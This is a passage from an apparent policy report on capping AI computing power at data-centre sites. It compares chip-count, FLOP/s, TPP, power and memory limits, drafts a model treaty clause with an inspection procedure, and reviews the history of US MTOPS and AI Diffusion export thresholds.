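The Omaha calculation measures everything at 8 bits, and some new chips improve mostly at other precisions. For example, NVIDIA's B300 is a newer version of its Blackwell GPU than the B200, but Epoch AI's site data count both as about 2.5 H100s at 8 bits. At 16 bits, Epoch AI lists 2,200 trillion FLOP/s for the B200 and 2,500 trillion for the B300. At 4 bits, it lists 13,500 trillion for the B300. If the B200's speed doubles between 8 and 4 bits, it reaches about 10,000 trillion, which would make the B300 35% faster.

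An operator who replaces B200s with B300s gets a different result under each cap:

- **Accelerators.** The operator keeps the same number of chips and gains 35% at 4 bits.
- **FLOP/s at 8 bits.** The result is the same, because the measure doesn't register the improvement.
- **Summed TPP.** The B300's TPP is 54,000 and the B200's about 40,000, so the operator has to install 26% fewer chips. Capacity at 4 bits stays level and capacity at 8 bits falls by 26%.
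- **Megawatts.** Epoch AI's site figures imply that a B300 needs about 5% more power, so slightly fewer fit. Capacity at 4 bits rises by about 28% and capacity at 8 bits falls by about 5%.

Whether a gain at 4 bits is a problem depends on the aim of the cap. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, while inference is more likely to use a 4-bit format. If the cap is meant to limit training, this upgrade does little harm until developers learn to train well at 4 bits. If it is meant to limit all AI work, the upgrade is a problem immediately because the site can serve more users, and only the TPP cap prevents that.

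The choice of precision also affects how much a megawatt cap seems to loosen. Omaha's present TPUs are worth about as many H100s at 16 bits as at 8. If its later ones resembled Rubin, which equals 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16, Buildings 4 and 5 would add 706,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits but only about 320,000 at 16. With that mix, the 237 MW cap would allow about 310,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, or 1.6 times the present capacity, so it would loosen much less for a developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic.

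### Countries with less efficient chips

US export controls keep Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips, and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can't use the most advanced manufacturing. Chinese sites therefore get less computing from each megawatt, so a megawatt cap that is the same for every country allows them less computing than sites with the best chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. It projects 141,000 on 351 MW in early 2028, so computing per megawatt would fall by about 16%. The next building planned there would use the Ascend 950DT, which has about half an H100's speed at 8 bits, while the 910Cs already on the site average about three-quarters. Epoch AI says the newer chip has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of about 665 mm², probably because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer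 produces too many defective large dies.

The table applies the 237 MW cap to sites with different chips. The figure for Colossus 2 comes from a newer Epoch AI listing, which puts the site at 1,246 MW, up from 946 MW.

| Site | Main chips | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Allowed by a 237 MW cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | NVIDIA H20 | 189 | 45,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, early 2028 | Ascend 910C and 950DT | 402 | 95,000 |
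| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | Ascend 910C | 476 | 113,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | Four TPU models | 838 | 199,000 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | NVIDIA GPUs | 1,184 | 281,000 |
| Google Omaha, mid-2028 | TPUs, including future models | 2,290 | 542,000 |

Under the same cap, Omaha could have 1.8 times as much computing power as Horinger today and 5.7 times as much in 2028. A Chinese negotiator who accepted today's gap would have to expect it to widen, because Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will trail NVIDIA's by three to four years until at least 2030.

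An accelerator cap would be even more unequal. At 8 bits, one Rubin is rated at 17.5 times the speed of an Ascend 950DT, so 382,000 accelerators could provide 3.4 million H100-equivalents in a country using Rubins and 193,000 in a country using Ascend 950DTs.

A FLOP/s cap allows both countries the same rated computing power. The country with weaker chips still pays more to use its allowance, because 199,000 H100-equivalents need about 490 MW at Horinger's projected efficiency and 87 MW at Omaha's. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that is roughly $19 billion compared with $3.3 billion. The country would have this disadvantage without any cap, and a FLOP/s cap doesn't add to it. Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to get less out of each rated FLOP, so achieved performance would still be somewhat unequal.

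These differences give governments opposite preferences. A country with the best chips can accept a megawatt cap because its sites will keep improving, while a country with weaker chips has good reason to insist on a FLOP/s cap or ask for a larger power allowance.

The inequality can reverse for inference. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is last in the table because its 213,000 H20s do so little arithmetic, but their total memory bandwidth equals that of about 255,000 H100s. Per megawatt, the site has about twice the memory bandwidth of one filled with H100s. A megawatt cap would therefore restrict Alibaba severely in training a large model, but much less in running one for a few users at a time.

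A bandwidth cap based on small pods would also affect countries unequally. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them, and its CloudMatrix system connects 384 over very fast links, compared with 72 in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack. A limit of 128 chips to a pod would leave the NVIDIA rack intact and force Huawei to divide its system into three. A full pod of 128 Ascend 950DTs would then match the rated speed of about 65 H100s at 8 bits, while 128 Rubins would match about 1,130.

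## Combining several measures in one rule

Each of the four metrics misses something that another would catch, so a drafter may want to use several in one law. How well that works depends on whether the law joins them with "or" or "and".

### Joining tests with "or" and with "and"

Suppose a law requires licences for large sites and sets two thresholds, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits and 14 MW of IT power. If the law joins them with "or", a site needs a licence once it passes either one, but if it joins them with "and", a site needs a licence only when it passes both.

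| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Licence under "or" | Licence under "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI site with H100s | 12,000 | 17 MW | Yes | Yes |
| AI site with TPUv7s | 12,000 | 9 MW | Yes | No |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 0 | 60 MW | Yes | No |

A rule that joins its tests with "or" covers more facilities, including the mine, which has no accelerators. Joining them with "and" excludes the mine, but it also excludes the second AI site, whose operator only had to buy efficient chips. Each test added with "and" gives operators another way to avoid the rule, because they only need to stay under one threshold. NVIDIA used such a gap when it lowered only the A800's bandwidth, and the 2023 US cluster definition had the same weakness.

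Joining measures with "and" is still useful for excluding harmless sites. For this reason, the Senate's S. 4214 combines its 20 MW threshold with a requirement for dense racks or liquid cooling. It then adds a test of use, joined with "or", to cover AI sites that the first two tests would exclude.

Drafters can also get the opposite of what they want by writing the rule as an exemption. "A site is exempt if it is below 10,000 H100-equivalents or below 14 MW" uses "or" but has the same effect as the "and" rule in the table. It would exempt the site with TPUv7s because of its low power. Stating which sites the rule applies to is safer.

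### The covered chip cluster

The fullest composite definition so far is the "covered chip cluster" in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It triggers registration and monitoring at the capacity of 16 H100s. Larger clusters are allowed only in facilities that their government has declared and opened to inspectors, so the same threshold is a cap on clusters outside declared facilities.

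The definition first adds together chips that form one cluster, meaning that they are in the same place, the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or they are networked to work on a job together. The agreement then applies if the cluster has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which is more than 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits (a summed TPP of 253,184) or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Meeting any one test is enough at each step, so coverage is about as broad as these tests allow.

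The figure of 16 H100s is based partly on the training thresholds. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is banned. The hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own it. The link speed of 25 Gbit/s is above that of almost any home or office internet connection and below that of AI networks.

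The definition still covers some ordinary sites. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Two unrelated tenants with ten H100s each in the same building would also form one covered cluster, because chips in the same place count together. Newer chips make this more common. A single server with eight of NVIDIA's B200s has a TPP of at least 288,000 and needs registration. Two Rubins also need registration.

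The test of whether chips are working together is the hardest to enforce. Inspectors who find a small group of chips may be unable to prove that it shares a computing job with groups elsewhere. The test is useful mainly once they have learned of the connection from a witness or a document.

A drafter who copies the definition should also tighten its opening words, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". The three tests for adding chips together define only a networked cluster, so "any set", read literally, could include unconnected chips in different countries.

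### The memory limit of April 2026

The original definition measured size only by computing capacity, and the version on If Anyone Builds It still does. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced the memory test on 9 April 2026. The full report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), followed in May and found that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only clusters too small to need registration.

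Rahman built a simulator to estimate how well such a scattered training run would work. It starts with the arithmetic that all the chips do and makes two adjustments:

Local-equivalent compute = total compute × efficiency

Quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × model-size factor

The efficiency factor, which is between 0 and 1, accounts for what a developer loses by exchanging updates rarely and in compressed form, and by averaging copies of the model that have diverged. The model-size factor accounts for computation wasted on a model that is too small for the amount of training it receives.

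That second loss is the reason for limiting memory. During training, the chips must store the model's parameters and several other numbers for each parameter. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could stay below the computing threshold and still hold a large model. The limit of 1,280 GB reduces the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer then has to accept a smaller model or divide a larger one among clusters, which requires more communication.

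According to the April post, the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and forces the developer to use five times as many clusters. Rahman's full report also gives the fivefold increase but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The 50% figure is better to cite because it refers to a specific case.

Both multiples are uncertain. The published experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency factors used models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model later trained over the internet, did better than several of the simulator's assumptions.

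Rahman rates the memory limit as moderately effective against both states and other actors, with a low burden on everyone else. Evasion is still possible, but it requires more clusters, and therefore more purchases, buildings and technicians, so sales records and whistleblowers become more useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks a memory limit might be sufficient. If it isn't, he suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, which would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive.

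### Which limit a cluster reaches first

The table gives the largest number of chips that stays within each limit. The computing column uses summed TPP. The specifications for the H20 and Rubin, and the GB200's TPP, come from the ratings used in earlier sections, except for Rubin's memory, which is NVIDIA's figure of 288 GB. All other specifications come from Rahman's report.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Computing limit allows | Memory limit allows | Reached first |
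|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 | Memory |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 | Memory |
| TPU v5p | 95 GB | 34 | 13 | Memory |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 26 | 10 | Memory |
| GH200 | 144 GB | 16 | 8 | Memory |
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | Both |
| GB200 (each GPU) | 192 GB | 6 | 6 | Both |
| TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 40 | Computing |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 1 | 4 | Computing |

The memory limit affects the H20 most, reducing the permitted number from 106 to 13. It also restricts the A100 and the Ascend 910C much more than the computing limit does. It doesn't change the number for Rubin, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory. A rule with only one of the two limits would therefore leave a gap for either old or new chips.

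The result in the H100 row depends on rounding. If an inspector uses the chip's 8-bit rating, 16 H100s total 253,312, slightly over the limit, although the limit was clearly meant to allow 16.

The law must also specify which memory counts. The agreement refers to "accelerator memory", while the April post refers to high-bandwidth memory. Rahman expects rendering farms to stay outside the rule because their cards use ordinary graphics memory. If graphics memory counted, 54 cards with 24 GB each would exceed the limit.

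In a cap on large sites, a memory limit would hardly constrain training. The limit matching a site with 10,000 H100s would be 800,000 GB. At the ratio in Rahman's report, about 14 bytes per parameter, that would hold a model with 57 trillion parameters during training. The limit could constrain inference, however. A TPP cap equal to 10,000 H100s allows about 66,900 H20s, and adding the memory limit would reduce that to 8,333. A drafter should therefore add a memory limit if the aim includes limiting inference, and can leave it out if the aim is only to limit training.

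### One ceiling, with the other units as evidence

A law could set a limit in every unit, but usually only the tightest one would constrain operators. For a site using H100s, 10,000 H100-equivalents and 14 MW of IT power are nearly the same limit. A site using TPUv7s would reach the computing limit at about 7 MW, so the power limit that negotiators had spent time setting would no longer have any effect.

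A better arrangement is to set the legal ceiling in one unit and require operators to declare the others as evidence. Exceeding the ceiling is a violation, but if the declared figures don't match, inspectors only ask questions. They can therefore use rough measurements without basing accusations on them.

The register in the agreement by Scher and colleagues is a good starting point for a site cap. Each government lists the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections of the chips in covered clusters, and updates the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips still count until officials certify their destruction. The cap would also need declared figures for power and rated computing performance.

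*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls one such comparison power accounting. Inspectors calculate the expected power draw from the type and number of chips and compare it with the actual draw. Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power for the supercomputers whose owners gave a figure. That is encouraging, but because the systems differ enormously in size, the correlation can be high even if the estimate for a single site is far off. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since only some owners included cooling.

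Power readings are weaker evidence when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. Inspectors should therefore treat a reading that matches the operator's declaration as supporting evidence, not proof.

### A worked inspection

Suppose the ceiling is a summed TPP of 158.4 million, equal to 10,000 H100s. An operator declares the following site:

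| Declared item | Figure | How inspectors check it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 9,600 H100s | 1,200 servers with eight each |
| Rated computing | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 8 bits; a summed TPP of 152 million | 9,600 times the official rating |
| IT power at full load | 13.6 MW | About 1.42 kW per H100 |
| Scale-out network | 9,600 links of 400 Gbit/s | One link per accelerator |

The figures are consistent, and the site is 4% below the ceiling. But if the hall also contains 2,400 undeclared H100s in 300 servers, the true TPP is about 190 million, 20% above the ceiling.

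*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the steps of an inspection visit. Before the visit, the operator sends the inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips, photograph what they find, and write a report that lists each discrepancy with the operator's explanation. At this site, they would also read the power meters and count the active network ports.

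| Finding | Innocent causes | What would point to undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown serial numbers | Recent repairs, typing errors | No matching removed chip or repair record |
| Too much power | Storage, other computing, cooling on the same meter | A circuit leading to unlisted servers |
| Too little power | Idle chips, maintenance, few customers | Servers that don't run, with the real chips elsewhere |
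| Too many network links | Storage, spare connections, planned expansion | Active links ending at unlisted servers |
| A chip faster than its declared rating | An outdated official rating, a mislabelled model | A newer model under an old label |

**Serial numbers.** Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 9,600 chips would replace about 43 a year, or 11 between quarterly updates of the register. A random sample of 59 servers contains 472 chips, so inspectors should expect to find at most one chip replaced since the last update, and finding ten would need an explanation.

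The replacement rate could be higher elsewhere. Rahman cites 419 hardware failures in 54 days during Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, though many such failures don't require a new GPU. Inspectors should therefore rely on the site's repair log rather than an assumed rate. The log pairs each new chip with the one it replaced, and real repairs leave the total unchanged.

**Excess power.** With the hidden servers running, the meter shows 17 MW of IT power instead of 13.6 MW. The extra 3.4 MW is enough for about 2,400 H100s at 1.42 kW each. Inspectors would have trouble noticing this from the whole facility's power, because estimates of what the declared site should draw vary by more than the hidden servers add. The declared site should draw 16 to 19 MW at 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, or about 14 MW with the lower multipliers that Epoch AI uses for its GPU cluster data.

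Inspectors can narrow it by running a test program on a few declared racks, measuring their power draw and multiplying by the number of racks. A satellite estimate would not help, because 17 MW is only 1.25 times the declared figure, well within the normal error.

**Low power.** Averages are even less informative than peaks. At 60–80% of capacity, the range Epoch AI gives as usual, the declared site would average 8 to 11 MW of IT power. *From Chips to Grids*, interface's study of AI's energy use in Europe, reports that clusters shared by several customers often run at only 30–40% utilisation. A low reading therefore usually has an innocent explanation, but it can mean that the declared chips have been moved elsewhere.

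In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors accuse three men connected to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to replace the missing equipment during inspections. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors should therefore choose servers at random, watch them run a test, and check who is showing them around. Because anyone can copy a sticker, Avellar and Grunewald suggest having a running chip confirm its identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

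In this example, inspectors find 12,000 active links of the kind used to connect accelerators, 2,400 more than the declaration explains. The extra links could connect storage or other equipment, so the inspectors trace some of the cables.

Converting each mismatch into a number of chips gives the strongest evidence. The extra power is enough to run about 2,400 H100s, and the extra links are enough to connect about the same number. New storage servers could explain the extra power, and unfinished expansion could explain some of the links, but neither is likely to produce the same chip count in both measures. If sales records also show that 12,000 chips were delivered to the operator, inspectors have good reason to demand entry to every room.

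Baker and colleagues propose further comparisons between declared work and what the chips are doing. For example, a declared job may run more slowly than it should, use too much power, or produce unexpected network traffic. These signs can reveal undeclared work on declared chips, which matters for a limit on training, but they don't show that a site exceeds its size cap. Bad software can also make a job run slowly.

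All of these checks begin with a declared site, so adding more units to a declaration doesn't help find an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall, before monitoring known sites or tracking new chips.

### The objection from complexity

Negotiators may reasonably object that composite rules are harder to agree on and explain. A country with inefficient chips will oppose a low power limit, while one whose chips have a lot of memory will oppose a low memory limit. Extra tests also create room for mistakes. Rahman, for instance, recommends a limit of 1,280 GB but later in the same report puts registration at 4,000 GB or more, apparently confusing the limit with an example.

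Arms control treaties have used both single and multiple limits. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty set one limit, 150 kilotons, for underground nuclear tests. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 deployed warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. Governments can therefore agree to limits on several measures at once, but START took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

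Setting one ceiling and using several kinds of evidence to check it answers much of the objection. The public and the negotiators need to understand only one limit, and technical annexes can contain the rest. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The annexes still need negotiation, but a disagreement about cable counts wouldn't have to delay agreement on the ceiling.

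### A model clause

The following clause is for a cap whose aim is to limit training. The numbers are illustrative.

> No site may contain accelerators with a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 158,400,000. The regulator shall publish one TPP for each accelerator model, which is the highest product of operations per second (in trillions, without sparsity) and bit length at any precision the hardware supports. Every accelerator on the site counts, with or without power, but the regulator may exempt sealed spares, up to 2% of the limit, and equipment that inspectors have verified as switched off during an upgrade. Data halls within five kilometres of each other are one site unless their operators prove that the halls are under separate control and have no direct link above 500 Mbit/s. Halls farther apart are one site while they train the same model. The operator shall declare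 every accelerator by model, serial number and location, together with peak IT power and the network layout, update the declaration every 90 days, and keep a log of repairs. Inspectors may enter every room, test equipment and install meters. A mismatch in this evidence is not in itself a violation, but if the operator cannot explain it within 14 days, the regulator may order a full count and require the operator to switch off the equipment concerned.

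The rule for distant halls uses the working-together test from MIRI's definition. A fast-link test would be easier to check, but most large companies already have links above 500 Mbit/s between their data centres, so it would count all of such a company's halls as one site.

A government that also wants to limit inference could add a memory ceiling of 800,000 GB to the first paragraph and count halls under common control together even if they are not linked.

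## Revising the number over time

The model clause sets its ceiling at 158,400,000 TPP, but any such figure will soon need revising. Better chips allow more computing power under a cap in megawatts or accelerators, as at Omaha. Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, which weakens every cap, even a perfect one in FLOP/s or TPP.

### What better algorithms do to a FLOP/s cap

Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 as a near-frontier model of 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. They expect a model trained at their proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

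To hold capability constant, the ceiling on a site would have to fall:

S(t) = S(0) / (1 + a)^t

S is the ceiling in FLOP/s, t the number of years, and a the yearly rate at which algorithms get more out of each operation. Data sheets don't list a, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing models from different years that reach the same score, and the answer depends on the test they choose. If, purely for illustration, algorithms doubled the value of each operation every year, a ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would have to fall to 1.25 × 10¹⁸ after three years, or from about 10,100 H100s to about 1,260.

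A ceiling can't follow that curve for long. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more actors can commit one and enforcement costs more. This is a strong argument for also restricting research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, because slower algorithmic progress means fewer and smaller cuts to the ceiling.

### Holding computing constant under a power cap

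The correction for hardware is easier because engineers can measure how efficient chips are:

M(t) = M(0) / (1 + g)^t

M(0) is the original limit in megawatts and g is the yearly growth in computing per megawatt. At g = 40%, close to the measured trends, a limit of 20 MW becomes 20 / 1.4³, or about 7.3 MW, after three years. The table also includes the 34% rate that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading systems and the 90% rate implied by Epoch AI's projection for the newest buildings at Omaha.

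| Years after the start | g = 34% | g = 40% | g = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 MW | 14.3 MW | 10.5 MW |
| 3 | 8.3 MW | 7.3 MW | 2.9 MW |
| 5 | 4.6 MW | 3.7 MW | 0.8 MW |

Assuming the wrong rate of chip improvement can make the cap far too loose or too strict. If the law assumed that chips improve by 40% a year and they actually improved by 90%, the computing allowed would still grow 2.5-fold in three years. In a country whose chips didn't improve at all, the same law would cut the computing allowed by almost two-thirds over the same period.

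The regulator could use last year's measured rate instead of an assumed one, but it would still have to choose which chips and what precision to measure. The choice matters because the B300 delivers more computing performance per megawatt than the B200 at 4-bit precision but not at 8-bit.

A falling limit also makes violations harder to detect. A facility with 7.3 MW of IT power draws roughly 9 to 10 MW in total, including cooling and other overhead, which is about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

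### Sites already built

Suppose a site opened with 20 MW of IT power and about 14,100 H100s. When the limit falls to 7.3 MW, its owner can either switch off about 9,000 of the chips or keep the site's original computing capacity by replacing all the H100s with chips that do 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. Either way, 12.7 MW of power and cooling capacity goes unused. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity accounts for about $480 million of the original investment.

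This seems needlessly harsh, since an owner who still runs the original chips has gained nothing from better hardware. A fairer rule would count each batch of chips against the limit in force when the owner installed it:

m₀ / M(0) + m₁ / M(1) + m₂ / M(2) + … ≤ 1

Here m₀ is the IT power of the chips installed at the start, m₁ that of chips installed after one year, and so on. The original 20 MW of H100s would use the whole allowance for as long as they ran. If the owner removed half of them in year three, the other 10 MW would use half the allowance and leave room for about 3.6 MW of new chips.

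The rule needs reliable installation dates, because an operator could pass off new chips as old ones. Inspectors would have to check serial numbers and models, and a regulator that already does this could simply cap FLOP/s.

### The American limits in MTOPS

The United States spent more than a decade revising a threshold for exports of high-performance computers, and its auditors documented the process unusually well. The threshold was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It determined which individual machines needed a licence and did not limit the total computing power at any site.

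*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, begins the series at 195 MTOPS in 1992. From 1996, the table shows the level for civilian buyers in "Tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia and India.

| Announcement or rule | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
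| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in these countries had lower limits at first. The Federal Register's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised their limit from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The 28,000 MTOPS limit that took effect in October 2000 applied to both groups.

Officials based these numbers on the market. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, officials expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000.

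#### What Congress required

A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Before each increase in the threshold, the President had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable machines, on every military use of computers up to the new level, and on how those uses would affect national security.

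A higher notification level did not take effect until 180 days after the President's report, a wait that Congress later cut to 60 days. The chronology in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) shows that the original delay was too long for the pace of the industry. The President reported the increase to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and the new notification level took effect on 26 February 2001. It lasted 22 days, until the increase to 85,000 on 20 March.

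Congress had time to object during the wait, but the reports contained little information to help it decide whether to. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the next increase "not adequately justified."

The increase to 190,000 began with a letter from an industry coalition, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The President's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

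President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls but had to keep them because of the 1997 law. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions.

#### Clusters of cheap computers

GAO's main criticism in 2000 was that buyers could get around the limit by linking machines that needed no licence. A Commerce advisory committee and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had both reported clusters of ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. Raising the number wouldn't have solved this, because the rule still measured one machine at a time.

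The evidence on clusters was more mixed than that comparison suggests. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster didn't match a stand-alone machine, while the State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. GAO warned in 2002 that the higher threshold would give countries computers they had struggled to build. Clustering weakened the control considerably, but these accounts don't show that it made the control worthless.

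A site cap handles clusters better because it adds up every machine inside the boundary. However, it doesn't count the combined size of several sites that an operator has linked.

### The change to adjusted peak performance

MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor benchmark, and a 1997 meeting of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two. GAO recommended an expert panel in December 2000, Commerce convened one in 2004, and the replacement took effect on 24 April 2006.

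The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance (APP), which is in essence a weighted sum:

APP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

R is a processor's peak speed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. The weight w is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

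The weights separated specialised supercomputers, which the government thought it could still control, from clusters of common processors, which it thought it couldn't. The bureau also mentions earlier suggestions to count processors, or to include memory or the bandwidth between processors. It rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

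The new formula, APP, dropped arithmetic on shorter numbers because, according to the bureau, counting it overstated scientific performance by up to a factor of two. AI accelerators now do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer, so a site cap based on APP would miss nearly all of that work. A law therefore needs a procedure for changing the unit its cap is measured in, as well as the limit.

The 2006 threshold was no better documented than the earlier ones. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of why officials had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives. The change freed 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002. The Defense Department replied that a complete review of military uses was impractical and that computers last only three to six years on average.

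The APP level soon needed revising too. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later notice showing that governments agreed in December 2009 to raise it and that the President's report reached Congress in February 2011.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an attempt to plan further ahead. It limited how much computing performance American exporters could send to each country, not the size of individual sites. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the allocation as 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, which equals about 49,900 H100s, or about 5,600 Rubins at the lower of their two TPP ratings.

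Every country had the same allocation except a list of close partners and the countries under arms embargoes (plus Macau). Officials would normally approve licences up to the limit and refuse them beyond it. A country could raise its limit by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the US government security commitments (Mayer Brown, 2025). The official list of countries that had earned an increase was still empty in July 2025, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

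In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau called the allocations a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability. It declined to schedule increases after 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

Limits for some companies did rise automatically. The text republished by CustomsMobile lets some approved companies from partner countries place up to 25% of their total AI computing power outside those countries, with no more than 7% in any one country. A company that doubled its total could double the amount it placed outside partner countries without any official changing the percentages.

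The rule never reached its first revision. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Officials were told not to enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed most of it, and that in the meantime companies had been unsure which parts still applied.

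### Who gains from delay

The MTOPS threshold became stricter as it aged. As computers improved, more ordinary machines crossed the threshold and needed licences, so manufacturers lost sales whenever a revision came late. They pressed for changes, and the threshold rose seven times between 1994 and 2002. A cap in megawatts or accelerators gets looser with age, so operators gain from every year of delay and officials have to push for a lower number, a situation with no example in the American record.

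As chips get cheaper, more operators will reach a FLOP/s cap, call it outdated, and ask for a higher one. Advocates of a strict cap will also call it outdated, because better algorithms will have made the same FLOP/s more valuable.

**A fixed number with periodic review** is the simplest method to write into a law. But if a review deadlocks, the old number stays in place, so anyone who benefits from it can keep it by prolonging the argument. Industry can also influence the review by supplying the forecasts, as it did in 2002. Officials may also propose a new number without explaining it, as the bureau did in 2024 with a link speed of 300 Gbit/s, which leaves outsiders with no calculation to challenge. A law should require officials to publish their data and method, and should state what happens if a review fails. If the cap lapsed after a failed review, operators would have a strong incentive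 to make reviews fail.

**An automatic formula** keeps changing the number while governments argue, so deadlock does less harm. Lobbying shifts to the formula's inputs. Under a power cap, a low measured value of g leaves operators with more megawatts, so chip makers gain by understating how efficient their products are. Independent tests would help. A formula can also go badly wrong when technology changes suddenly, and if governments have to agree on every correction, those who benefit from the error can block it.

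A technical body can respond faster than a legislature, but many of the specialists who could serve on it work for the companies it would regulate. The Commerce Department's advisory committee included industry representatives, as did the working group behind the 2006 threshold. An international body can also stall. Scher and colleagues would require only a few parties to agree to a change, starting with an Executive Council of the United States and China. If the council needed unanimity, either country could block a revision, and the one that benefited from the existing number would have good reason to do so.

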